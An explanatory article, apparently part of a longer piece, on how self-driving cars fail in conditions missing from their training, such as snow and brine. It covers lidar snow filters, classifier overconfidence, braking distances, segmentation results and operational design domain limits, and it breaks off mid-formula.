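# Unknown unknowns for autonomous vehicles: snow and other conditions outside a car's training

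## What an unknown unknown is for a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that a computer can drive with nobody at the wheel. It combines sensors (cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) with software that has partly learned to drive from recorded examples. No set of recordings covers everything that happens on a road, so the car will eventually meet a condition missing from its examples, such as snow in a region where it rarely falls. People often call such a condition an "unknown unknown", but the phrase is unclear, because the engineers who built the car know what snow is.

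### The system and its stated limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis within a specific set of conditions. The task includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

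*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, divides an autonomous system's work into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings. Perception software identifies features in the recordings, such as pedestrians and lane lines. A planner predicts what may happen next and chooses a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out. The understand and decide stages use learned models.

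A learned model is a program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The model's training distribution is the set of conditions in those examples and how often each one occurs. If engineers fit a model to a million street scenes in sunshine and none in snow, testing it on similar scenes shows how well it works in sunshine but very little about how well it works in other conditions. An input is out-of-distribution, or OOD, if it differs so much from the training distribution that those test results no longer indicate how well the model will handle it.

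The operational design domain, or ODD, is a statement, written by people, of the conditions in which the automated driving system (ADS) is supposed to work, including the streets, speeds, weather and hours. Engineers grade automation from level 0 to level 5, partly by ODD. A level 4 system, such as a robotaxi that serves one city, drives without human help inside a limited ODD. A level 5 system drives without human help and has no such limits.

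When the ADS cannot complete a trip, it has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Proposed guidance for the United Nations rules, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, lists stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or at the nearest parking spot as possible examples. The ADS can make these stops only if some part of the system detects a reason to stop, and no part does when the problem is an unknown unknown.

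### Unknown to whom?

Suppose a company has trained its car in a warm city, and one morning it snows there. Whether the snow is an unknown unknown depends on whose knowledge we mean. Madala and Do make this point in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), where they distinguish between what is known to the engineers and safety analysts, to the vehicle as a whole, and to each learned model inside it.

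The scheme classifies a matter by whether it lies within the party's knowledge and whether the party has identified it. In set notation, everything there is to know, $U$, divides into what the party knows, $K$, and the rest, $N$. $K$ consists of direct knowledge, $D$, and whatever the party can infer from it, $I$. An unknown unknown lies in $N$ and nobody has noticed it. With a known unknown, the party has just enough in $D$ to recognise that something is there, but too little to draw conclusions about it. An "unknown known" lies mostly in $I$, meaning that the party could have worked it out from what it knew but didn't.

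A car or a model "knows" things only figuratively, so a checkable definition is useful. A machine handles a condition if its output is right, and it "knows" that it is failing if some component raises a flag when the output can't be trusted. An unknown unknown, for any of the three parties, is a condition that the party neither handles nor knows that it fails to handle. A known unknown is a condition that somebody has recognised as not handled, so it can be excluded, tested for or trained for.

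For the engineers, snow is at worst a known unknown, and they may well have excluded it from the ODD. It could also be an unknown known, if everyone on the team knew about snow but nobody asked what the car would do in it. Madala and Do's example of an unknown known is a team that knows people of every race walk the streets but assumes, without checking, that its pedestrian detector works equally well on all of them. As an unknown unknown for engineers, they suggest a pedestrian whose reflective costume leads to a collision that no one on the team had imagined.

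A vehicle can have the right information and still fail to use it, depending on how its software combines sensor data. If the lidar detects a pedestrian but the camera model misses her, and the software gives the camera priority, the car drives on as if the road were clear. Madala and Do class this as an unknown known for the vehicle. Their example of an unknown unknown is snow. The car's makers never trained it for snowy weather because snow was so unlikely where it operates, and when snow falls, the car either cannot process the information or ignores it.

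A blind spot in an individual model can be harmless. A model that only detects traffic signs can't detect pedestrians, but that's fine as long as another model does. A run-time monitor checks during the drive whether the system can still handle the conditions. It can turn a model's unknown unknown into a known unknown by flagging that the model is uncertain about its input.

Madala and Do are not entirely consistent about how the three viewpoints relate. They write that if the engineers have never heard of a condition, it stays an unknown unknown for the vehicle and the model too, because nobody designed for it. But they also observe that learned models generalise and so sometimes give the right output on inputs unlike anything in training. The second claim seems right, and it weakens the first. A detector trained without any snowy images might still find a bus in light flurries, but without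 that data there are no grounds for counting on it.

Some conditions escape all three parties. Road crews may spray brine (salt water) on the road before a freeze, and it can dry into long pale streaks that run along the lane and look a lot like lane lines. Suppose the engineers have always lived where roads don't freeze, and brine is on nobody's list. The model was never trained on it, and nothing in the car flags it. The streaks can appear on a clear, dry morning before any snow has fallen, when a rule against driving in snow would not yet apply.

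Once a car has followed a streak of brine out of its lane and the engineers have watched the recording, brine becomes a known unknown for them. But the model hasn't changed, so the car will make the same mistake again unless somebody retrains the model, adds a check or keeps the car off treated roads.

### Hazards when nothing is broken

Traditional car safety engineering deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a software bug, which ISO 26262 covers. A car that follows a brine streak has no such fault, because every part works as built. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) covers such cases in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

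SOTIF describes harm as the end of a causal chain. The chain starts with a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification (nobody specified an uncommon road sign, so the system can't process it) or a limit of the equipment, such as a sensor's range. The insufficiency has no effect until the car meets a triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road. The car then behaves hazardously and may hurt someone if other traffic or a person is in the way. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever led it to mistake the sign for a vehicle.

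*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a simpler case, a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. It works as intended on a straight road, but on a curve it detects a slower car ahead late. In the warm city, the insufficiency might be a lane detector that treats any long pale stripe as a lane line. That flaw would be present on every sunny mile, but brine would be the first thing to trigger it.

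The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The entries below show where the warm-city case fits.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: snow hides the lane markings; the engineers have listed this and not yet dealt with it | Area 1: ordinary rain, which the engineers have tested and the car handles |
| Unknown | Area 3: brine streaks that look like lane lines | Area 4: a snowman on a lawn, which nobody listed and the car passes without trouble |

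Madala and Do summarise the aim as enlarging Area 1 and shrinking the two hazardous areas, 2 and 3. Engineers can go through Area 2 case by case, assess each risk and then change the system or restrict its use. They cannot do this for Area 3 because they do not know what is in it. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires statistics-based testing for Area 3 to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. One example target from ISO is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

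That kind of evidence covers only the conditions in the run. Ten thousand clean hours in a warm city's summer provide evidence about heat, glare and thunderstorms, but almost none about ice. In the four areas, "known" usually means known to the engineers, which is Madala and Do's main complaint about how people read the standard. Engineers can fully document snow and place it in Area 2 while the car still drives through it as if the surface were dry.

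### Why the ODD and the training data are different regions

A car can stay inside its ODD and still meet conditions its models have not learned, because the training distribution does not cover the whole ODD. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this in a figure. The largest region, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. Inside it lies C, the ODD. The model's coverage, M, approximates C but leaves out parts where the developers did not collect enough data or collected faulty data. M also contains holes, B, where the data existed but the model failed to learn from it.

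The paper illustrates the gaps with a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but may be outside what the model has learned. A sign can also end up in B if the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score and the model failed to learn that sign.

Whether the snow day is inside the ODD depends on how the engineers defined it. If the ODD is "all public streets in the city, day and night" and does not mention weather, the snow is inside the ODD but outside the training data. If the ODD excludes snowfall, the snow is outside both. Snow can also be in the training data but outside the ODD, as when a company has plenty of snowy recordings from another city but forbids driving in snow until it has finished testing. The brine on a dry morning is inside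 the ODD under either wording. A check on the ODD can catch only what the engineers thought to write down, so Hodge and colleagues consider it essential to safety to know when the system has entered the uncovered part of C.

Let $x$ be the input, such as a camera image, and $y$ the correct label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. A model trained on daytime images and deployed at night faces such a shift. Snow causes largely the same kind of shift, because the images look different but a pedestrian in them is still a pedestrian. Brine is arguably a harder problem if the model relies on the feature "long pale stripe along the road", because such stripes were lane lines on nearly every day of training but often aren't on a road treated with brine.

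A level 5 car's ODD covers the whole world, so C equals W and every gap in the model lies inside the ODD. Madala and Do assume a level 5 car. Its engineers can't exclude snow from the ODD, whereas the makers of a level 4 car can.

### Rare and never encountered

Discussions of edge cases tend to confuse how rare a condition is with whether a model has encountered it in its data. Rarity depends on the place, so snow is rare in Phoenix and routine in Minneapolis. The European Commission describes edge cases by their "exceptionally low probability of occurrence". Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, instead proposes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that an edge case is anything under-represented in or missing from the training data, however common it is on the street. People in bright yellow clothing are not rare, but his team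 once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting them, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

Koopman's definition is more useful for predicting what a model will do. The two properties are still linked, because rare things tend to be missing from data. Koopman compares this to learning a lottery's payouts from a million tickets, which probably won't include a million-dollar prize even though such prizes exist. Similarly, suppose a city gets snow on one day in ten years on average, and a company records there every day for two years. If we treat days as independent, the chance that its recordings contain no snow is about $(1 - 1/3650)^{730} \approx 0.82$. Even though the company sampled the city faithfully, its model was most likely trained without any snow.

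Some conditions missing from the training data are also further from it than others. Koopman imagines training data with two clusters, dry days and wet days. A road that is still damp after rain falls between them, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen road is far from both clusters, so the model has no basis for a response.

### Four answers

Developers, regulators and researchers have four answers to unknown unknowns, and most developers combine them. Regulators tend to rely on restricting the conditions in which a car drives itself. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft global regulation that requires makers to state their system's ODD, including weather. The UN adopted its first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, and these also require makers to monitor performance after deployment,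 according to UN News (2026). Safety researchers such as Hodge and colleagues put more emphasis on detecting novelty during the drive. Developers have traditionally trained the system until the condition is familiar, and they now use a good deal of simulation to do so. The robotaxi company Motional has built a tool to mine its fleet's data, less than 1% of which is helpful, its chief executive told an audience in January 2026, according to Tech Brew. Koopman favors the fourth answer, which is to assume that surprises never end, and wants remote human assistants to help when the car encounters one. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, shares that assumption, but he told Tech Brew that trying to collect every case doesn't work very well and that he would rather build cars that can reason about unfamiliar situations.

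## How a system that has never seen snow fails in it

In Madala and Do's example, a car caught in snow either cannot process the information or ignores it. These are different failures, and the planner can add a third. A system ignores an input when the information never reaches the decision, perhaps because a filter deletes it. It confidently misreads an input when it assigns the wrong meaning and no component flags a problem. It can also recognise a hazard but respond wrongly, for instance by detecting snow and then braking as late as it would on dry asphalt.

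An error at one stage doesn't always lead to a dangerous action. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that encounters a kind of stop sign missing from its training. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. The danger depends on how later stages handle the error, so it makes sense to trace the effects of snow through the car's stages in order.

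### What the sensors record

A lidar sends out near-infrared pulses and records each echo as a point with a position and an intensity. One sweep produces a cloud of points. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) list three ways falling snow degrades the cloud: flakes return their own echoes, hide objects behind them, and weaken the pulses that get through. In their recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, flakes made up about 9% of the points on average and 28% in the worst case.

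The false lidar points caused by snow cluster close to the car. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *IDSOR*, simulated rain and snow at several rates and fitted the distances of the false points with a gamma distribution of shape 2.15 and scale 2.38, which has a mean of about 5 m. A lidar can seldom detect a flake beyond 10 to 20 m. A false obstacle 5 m ahead leaves almost no time to check whether it is real.

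The amount of lidar clutter that snow causes is hard to predict from the weather report. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* found that the number of false echoes varied greatly between snowy days and that heavier snowfall sometimes produced fewer of them, possibly because snow had built up on the sensor and weakened its signal. If so, a snow-covered lidar can pick up fewer false echoes than a clean one, and a low count doesn't prove that conditions are good.

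Fog and snowfall also cut lidar's detection distance, by 25% in a measurement by Kutila and colleagues that *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* cites. Kutila's team had no accurate record of how much snow was falling, so the figure is only a rough guide. Water on asphalt absorbs laser energy and leaves gaps in the point cloud where the road should be, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Slush would presumably do the same.

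Falling snow reduces contrast in camera images because the flakes scatter light on its way to the lens. A white van on a snow-covered road under an overcast sky has little contrast to begin with. Slush on the lens cover is worse, since it blocks the same part of the view in every frame until it comes off.

Snow degrades radar less than lidar. Automotive radar commonly uses waves about 4 mm long, thousands of times longer than lidar's, and dry flakes scatter little of their energy. Radar can still measure the distance and speed of a car ahead through snowfall that fills a lidar scan with clutter. But it can't read signs or detect paint on a road, and thick wet snow on its cover can weaken its signal. Radar can sometimes still help a car stay on the road. *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (Khurram, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method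 that follows a road by detecting the reflectors along its edge.

### Filters that delete the flakes

An obvious remedy is to filter out the false points before any other software uses the scan. In *LIORNet*, Park and Shim (2026) divide such filters into distance-based, intensity-based and learning-based types.

A distance filter relies on the fact that flakes are isolated while points on a solid surface have close neighbours. For each point $i$, the simplest version computes $\bar{d}_i$, the average distance to its nearest neighbours. It then takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these values over the whole scan and deletes every point for which

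$$\bar{d}_i > \mu + s\sigma,$$

where the engineer chooses $s$. The trouble is that lidar beams fan out. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points on a wall are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 m and 35 cm apart at 100 m, so a distant wall begins to resemble scattered flakes. Two later filters correct for this. DROR searches for neighbours in a radius that grows with range, and DSOR loosens the threshold with range. Park and Shim nonetheless warn that distance filters still risk removing valid points on faraway objects.

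An intensity filter deletes weak echoes. *Generalizing Unsupervised Lidar Odometry Model from Normal to Snowy Weather Conditions* (2025) found that a cutoff at 1% of the highest intensity removed most of the flakes in its scans. But real objects also return weak echoes if they are dark or far away. Park and Shim's own learned filter trains on labels that mark a point as snow if its echo is weak, its reflectivity is zero, it lies on no edge and it has few neighbours. These checks protect walls and cars, but they may not protect a black tyre lying in the road 60 m ahead with two or three faint points on it.

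Yan and Bengtsson tested snow filters on a snowy sequence of 170,882 hand-labelled points. They measured recall, the share of snow points that a filter removed, and precision, the share of removed points that were snow.

| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DROR (distance) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DSOR (distance) | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DDIOR (distance and intensity) | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| IDSOR (distance and intensity, the paper's own) | 0.93 | 0.91 |

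DDIOR removed the most snow, but more than half of the points it deleted belonged to the road, cars and other objects. It deleted about 109 of these points for every 100 snow points in the scan. The comparison is a little unfair to DDIOR, since Yan and Bengtsson used its published settings but tuned the other filters themselves. However, a car in a warm city would probably also be using settings chosen by someone else.

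The averages also don't show which objects the filters delete. Yan and Bengtsson added simulated heavy rain to a scan of a Swedish railway crossing. DSOR and DROR both kept the vehicle and the three pedestrians, but DSOR deleted the signal towers on both sides of the track completely, and DROR deleted parts of them. The same filters are also used to remove snow, and thin structures with few points on them are at risk there too.

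Once a tower has been deleted from a scan, no later stage can recover it. The recognition model receives the cleaned scan and may label everything left in it correctly, so the car can ignore an input that its sensor recorded.

Whether filtering is worth the risk depends on the snow and the sensor. Yang and Bos ran car detectors on raw and filtered scans and compared their average precision, a score that rises with the cars found and falls with false alarms. Filtering raised the score by 6.72 percentage points in the heavy Michigan snow. It made almost no difference on CADC, a Canadian winter dataset with fewer flakes in each scan and a coarser lidar.

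### A classifier with no word for snowbank

Suppose that the scan now contains a snowbank and that the recognition model knows three classes: car, pedestrian and road. The model is closed-set, meaning that it has to divide all its confidence among the classes in its list. It gives each class a score and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total. If the snowbank gets scores of 6 for car, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for road, then

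$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^6}{e^6 + e^2 + e^1} = \frac{403.4}{403.4 + 7.4 + 2.7} \approx 0.98.$$

The 98% means that "car" scored much higher than "pedestrian" and "road", but it doesn't show whether the object belongs to any of the three classes. The percentage depends only on the differences between the scores. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −4, −8 and −9, and the result is still 98%, even though the evidence for every class is now much weaker.

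Practical detectors often include a "background" outcome, so they can report that there is no object, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the detector labels a snowbank as a parked car, the robotaxi might wait behind it for the "car" to move, while labelling it as background leaves it out of the planner's input, and the robotaxi may drive into it.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large class of networks, confidence rises as inputs become less familiar. Their result covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus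 a constant.

When almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, the score for class $k$ is $\alpha (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the leading class and the rest grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the leading class's softmax probability approaches 1. In the snowbank example, leaving the constants aside, doubling the input doubles the scores to 12, 4 and 2. The probability of "car" rises from 98% to 99.96%, even though the input is now further from anything in the training data.

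Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. Snow also doesn't change an image by scaling it up. The evidence for images therefore has to come from experiments. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kinds and 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which every available answer was wrong. A confidence cutoff low enough to accept 95% of the new animal and vehicle photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

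Training the network to be unsure about random noise lowered its confidence on house numbers to 26%. Its confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show different things from the training photographs but are similar in style. The second result is probably the better guide to snow, since a snowy street looks much more like a sunny street than a house number looks like the training photographs. Confidence does not automatically fall with distance from the training data, but other changes to the network can help. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a class for unfamiliar inputs removes the unlimited confidence.

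### Where the lane was

The car also has to work out where it is, usually to within a fraction of a lane. It can do this by detecting lane lines, by matching its sensor data to a stored map, or by adding up its own movements from one scan to the next, and snow interferes with all three.

Lane lines disappear first. When snow half-covers the markings, people infer the rest from what they can still see. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?* says that a convolutional network, which builds up from local patterns in an image, cannot do this. Newer models that combine images with language may be better at using context, but no model can find paint under 10 cm of snow. A person in that situation follows the tyre tracks of other cars instead.

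Map matching fails less visibly. Suppose the map puts the kerb 3 m to the right of the car's proper path, but a plough has left a snowbank whose face is only 2 m to the right. If the software matches the snowbank to the mapped kerb, it calculates that the car has drifted 1 m to the right and steers 1 m to the left, towards oncoming traffic. Every measurement is accurate, and the only error is identifying the snowbank as the kerb. Human drivers also move left around a snowbank, but they do so because they see that the road has narrowed, and they watch for oncoming traffic.

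Software that tracks a car's position by adding up its movements compares successive laser scans. Falling flakes are in different places in each scan, so the software may mistake their motion for the car's own. Deleting the flakes first helps, but it doesn't solve the problem of settled snow. *LiDAR-Based Long-Term Mapping in Snow-Covered Environments* describes a method for recognising settled snow from how it reflects laser light. The strength of the reflection also depends on the angle at which the beam hits the surface, so the method combines measurements a robot takes from several viewpoints.

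### Braking for a surface the planner has not learned

Assume that everything so far has gone well: the car has detected the snow, found its lane and identified a stopped truck ahead. It can still hit the truck. The distance a car needs to stop, once its brakes are on, is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is 9.8 m/s² and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. A typical value for dry asphalt is 0.7, and 0.2 is plausible for packed snow. At 40 mph, or 17.9 m/s, the car needs about 23 m on the asphalt and about 82 m on the snow.

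If the planner assumes dry asphalt and starts braking 23 m from the truck, the car will still be going about 34 mph when it reaches the truck. To stop within 23 m on snow, the car would have to be going no faster than about 21 mph when it starts braking.

Snow also shortens the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle. Suppose the lidar can detect the truck at 100 m on a clear day, and snowfall reduces that by a quarter, as in Kutila's measurement. The car now detects the truck at 75 m but needs 82 m to stop. It would hit the truck even if it braked immediately and estimated the friction perfectly. The car can safely avoid this only by slowing down before the truck comes into range.

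Cameras and lidar don't measure friction directly. A car can estimate it from how its wheels slip, but mostly only once it is already braking or accelerating. Khurram and colleagues describe the usual workaround as a set of rules, such as leaving a longer gap and driving more slowly when the system detects rain or fog. These rules work if they cover the weather the car encounters and set the right gaps and speeds for it. A planner trained on recordings of driving in a warm city may have no example of a car braking hard and failing to stop.

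Khurram and colleagues' own system, which they tested in a driving simulator, separates recognition from response unusually well. A language model receives a written description of the weather and picks an action, such as accelerating or changing lanes. In one example, the description mentions slight fog, rain and wet roads. The model's output includes the risk of losing control by accelerating too fast, then selects moderate acceleration from a low speed on an empty road and scores that choice 0.76. The choice seems reasonable, but the researchers had supplied the correct weather, and the model still had to determine how much acceleration was safe. A driverless car failed at this sort of response in a flood in San Antonio.

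### Clear-weather models tested in snow

Researchers have measured failures of recognition much more thoroughly than failures of response, mostly with lidar segmentation, in which a model labels every point in a scan as car, person, road and so on. The usual score is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, it divides the number of points that both the model and the human annotators assigned to that class by the number that either assigned to it, then averages the results over all classes. If 100 points belong to cars and the model labels 100 points as car, but only 80 of them correctly, the score for the car class is 80/120, or 67%.

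In *Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a standard model, MinkNet, only on SemanticKITTI, a set of clear-weather scans from Germany. They then tested it on SemanticSTF, which contains real scans in fog, rain and snow. The model's mIoU was 63.8 in clear weather and 21.4 in snow.

Some lidar models do much worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on four range-view models in *Towards Generalized Range-View LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather*. A range-view model first flattens the scan into an image, which makes it fast enough for a moving car. When several points fall on the same pixel, the software commonly keeps the nearest one, so a flake 5 m away can replace the pedestrian behind it. MinkNet instead divides the space into small cubes, so the flake and the pedestrian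 fall in different cubes.

| Model, trained in clear weather only | mIoU, clear weather | mIoU, snow | mIoU, snow, with the researchers' additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinkNet (cubes) | 63.8 | 21.4 | 34.1 |
| CENet (range view) | 60.9 | 3.2 | 15.8 |
| RangeNet++ (range view) | 46.5 | 4.5 | 28.1 |
| SalsaNext (range view) | 59.7 | 3.9 | 21.9 |
| RangeViT (range view) | 59.6 | 6.4 | 26.2 |

MinkNet and three of the four range-view models score about the same on clear days. A developer in a warm city who compared them on local data would not learn that one of them keeps a third of its score in snow while the others keep almost none. Across all the bad weather in the test, the four unmodified range-view models scored 0.0 on people.

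The additions in the last column change how the model handles its input, without adding any snow data. Much of the benefit comes from how the model treats intensity. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that bad weather shifts the intensity of the echoes much more than the positions of the points. When they withheld intensity from MinkNet, its score in snow rose from 21.4 to 32.1, while its score in clear weather fell by 1.2 points. The model had learned to rely on intensity, which was a useful cue on clear days in Germany but unreliable in snow.

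Yang, Hu and colleagues list an "Oracle" score of 53.7 in snow, which can help separate the effect of the snow from the effect of the training. By convention, such a score belongs to a model trained on the bad-weather dataset itself. If that is what it means here, such training would recover about 32 of the 42 points that MinkNet lost, or roughly three quarters, which suggests that the scans still contain most of the information a model needs. The split is rough because the two datasets come from different vehicles and places, so some of the drop would have occurred without any snow.

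Average scores also don't show who is at risk. *Source-Only Cross-Weather LiDAR via Geometry-Aware Point Drop* (2025) reports that two improved clear-weather methods reach an mIoU of 35.8 and 38.9 across all bad weather. Both score about 83 on cars, but only 1.2 and 3.7 on bicycles.

Yang and Bos found a trend in the other direction when they tested five car detectors, all trained on clear-weather scans, on 4,100 frames of Michigan winter driving. All five detectors got better as the number of snowflakes per frame rose. The falling flakes did hurt detection, since filtering them out raised the scores at every level of snowfall, but cars in the snowier frames had more lidar points on them, with a correlation of 0.82 between snowfall and points per car. Yang and Bos suggest that settled snow makes a car slightly bigger and gives it a matt surface, which sends light back to the sensor at angles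 where polished paint would reflect it away. The same trend appeared in the Canadian data.

This doesn't contradict the drops in the table, because Yang and Bos compared light snow with heavy snow, not clear weather with snow, and counted only cars. They have not yet tested whether pedestrians benefit, and a person in a dark coat who brushes the snow off probably won't. Their result is a good reason to distrust comparisons that treat "heavy snow" as a single cause. They criticise an earlier study by Sun and colleagues for pooling four datasets recorded with different lidars. That study reported that heavy snow cut vehicle detection by up to 50%.

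None of these experiments required a car to stop, so they don't show how a drop in mIoU affects the risk of a crash. A model can lose 40 points on hedges and fences without causing a crash, while a one-point loss can include a missed cyclist.

### Where combining sensors helps

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several kinds of sensor, helps most when the sensors fail for different reasons. Radar and lidar work well together in snowfall because the flakes that clutter a lidar scan barely affect radar. Khurram and colleagues cite work by Chae and colleagues in which fusing lidar with a radar that also measures height consistently improved object detection across several kinds of weather. The gain is for objects such as cars, which radar detects well. Fusion does not solve the problem of slippery roads, and it helps little with lane lines under snow, which cameras and lidar cannot detect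 and which radar cannot detect even on a clear road.

The software also has to determine which sensor is more reliable. Madala and Do's car also had sensor fusion, but it gave priority to a camera that missed a pedestrian who was in its lidar data. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured a small version of this problem inside a single lidar by processing the points' positions and intensities in separate branches and then combining the results. Across all the bad weather, positions alone gave an mIoU of 37.3, and combining the two sets of results in the simplest way lowered it to 36.5. Their full method reached 42.5 by training the branches to carry different information and, at each point, giving more weight to the branch with the smaller estimated uncertainty.

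## Restricting the conditions in which the car may drive

Most of the failures that snow causes in sensors, models and planners disappear if the car stays parked when it snows. Suppose a car spends a share $P(c)$ of its driving time in condition $c$ and causes harm there at a rate $h(c)$. Its overall rate of harm is

$$R = \sum_c P(c)\,h(c).$$

Better sensors and more training lower $h(\text{snow})$, but the developer then has to show by how much. Keeping the car off the road in snow instead makes $P(\text{snow})$ zero, so the product $P(\text{snow})\,h(\text{snow})$ is zero whatever the value of $h(\text{snow})$. Nobody then needs to estimate $h(\text{snow})$, and the car doesn't need to be able to handle snow.

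Keeping cars off the road when it snows causes little disruption where snow is rare. In a city with one day of snow every ten years, a fleet that stays in its depot on that day loses about 0.03% of its service days. In Minneapolis, the same rule would keep the fleet in its depot for a good part of the winter. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) argue that validating a self-driving car takes far more than restricting it to a geographic area. But they accept that many vehicles won't have to deal with every hazard on the paper's long list if those vehicles can adopt limited ODDs.

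The rule works only if somebody thinks of snow beforehand, defines the limit by something measurable, and gets the cars off the road in time.

### From a taxonomy to a limit

Engineers can build an ODD from a taxonomy, a ready-made set of categories, by marking which ones the car can handle. Khastgir (2020) provides one in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a specification for the British Standards Institution (BSI) also known as PAS 1883. It divides the car's surroundings into scenery, environmental conditions and moving things. Snowfall is an environmental condition, but snow lying on the road is a surface condition and belongs to scenery. An ODD that excludes only snowfall therefore still allows the car to drive on snow-covered roads.

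ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard also known as ISO 34503, drew on the British list. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard. Under that standard, a broad category includes everything beneath it, so a maker that permits "rainfall" without further detail also permits cloudbursts. A maker whose car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, has to specify that limit.

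ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain (the conditions that a place will present) and the current operational domain (the conditions around the car now). Engineers compare the ODD with the target domain before they launch a service, and the car or its dispatcher compares it with the current domain during the drive.

The format of an ODD matters as well as its categories. Khastgir reproduces the ODD of a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London as both a checklist and text. In the checklist, the entry for ice is "No" and the entry for snow on the ground is "Small depths only". The text allows snow on the ground without restricting its depth. Neither version gives a depth in centimetres.

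ASAM, a standards body for car development and testing, has outlined a language called OpenODD for writing an ODD as statements a computer can evaluate. Every situation must be either inside or outside the ODD. For example, "Motorways, but not in rain" is written as `SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain`.

A limit written as code can still be wrong. In one of ASAM's examples, "too cold" means below 20 °C in the explanation and in one version of the code, but below −20 °C in the other version. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) warns that people will base safety decisions on ODD descriptions, and that dangerous errors are especially likely when the language changes. It proposes tying every ODD to one version of the language.

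### A worked limit for snow

Suppose the robotaxi company in the warm city wants to allow a few flurries but nothing that makes the road slippery. It could permit driverless trips at up to 40 mph only while all four conditions below hold. The numbers are illustrative.

| Quantity | Limit | What the car can measure | What an outside source has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowfall rate | Light snow: visibility above 1 km | Rough signs, such as lidar clutter and lost contrast | Readings from weather radar, stations or human observers |
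| Accumulation on the road | Less than 5 mm | Whether the road looks white, but seldom how deep the snow is | Reports from road crews, roadside cameras or staff |
| Road-surface temperature | Above 2 °C | Air temperature, and surface temperature if it has an infrared sensor | Readings from sensors further along the route, and forecasts |
| Friction coefficient | At least 0.3 | Friction while the tyres slip under braking or acceleration | Reports from cars ahead or from road-weather stations |

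Rain can be measured in millimetres per hour, but Khastgir writes that meaningful snowfall rates are difficult to measure, and that the effect on a vehicle may depend more directly on how fast snow builds up on surfaces. PAS 1883 therefore grades snowfall by how far a person can see, with more than 1 km counted as light, 0.5 to 1 km as moderate and less than 0.5 km as heavy, but a driverless car has no person in it to judge this. Khastgir also notes, in discussing airborne particles, that visibility applies directly only to sensors that use the same wavelengths as the human eye, which lidar does not.

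The friction limit comes from solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for $\mu$. If the car can detect an obstacle at a distance $R$, it needs

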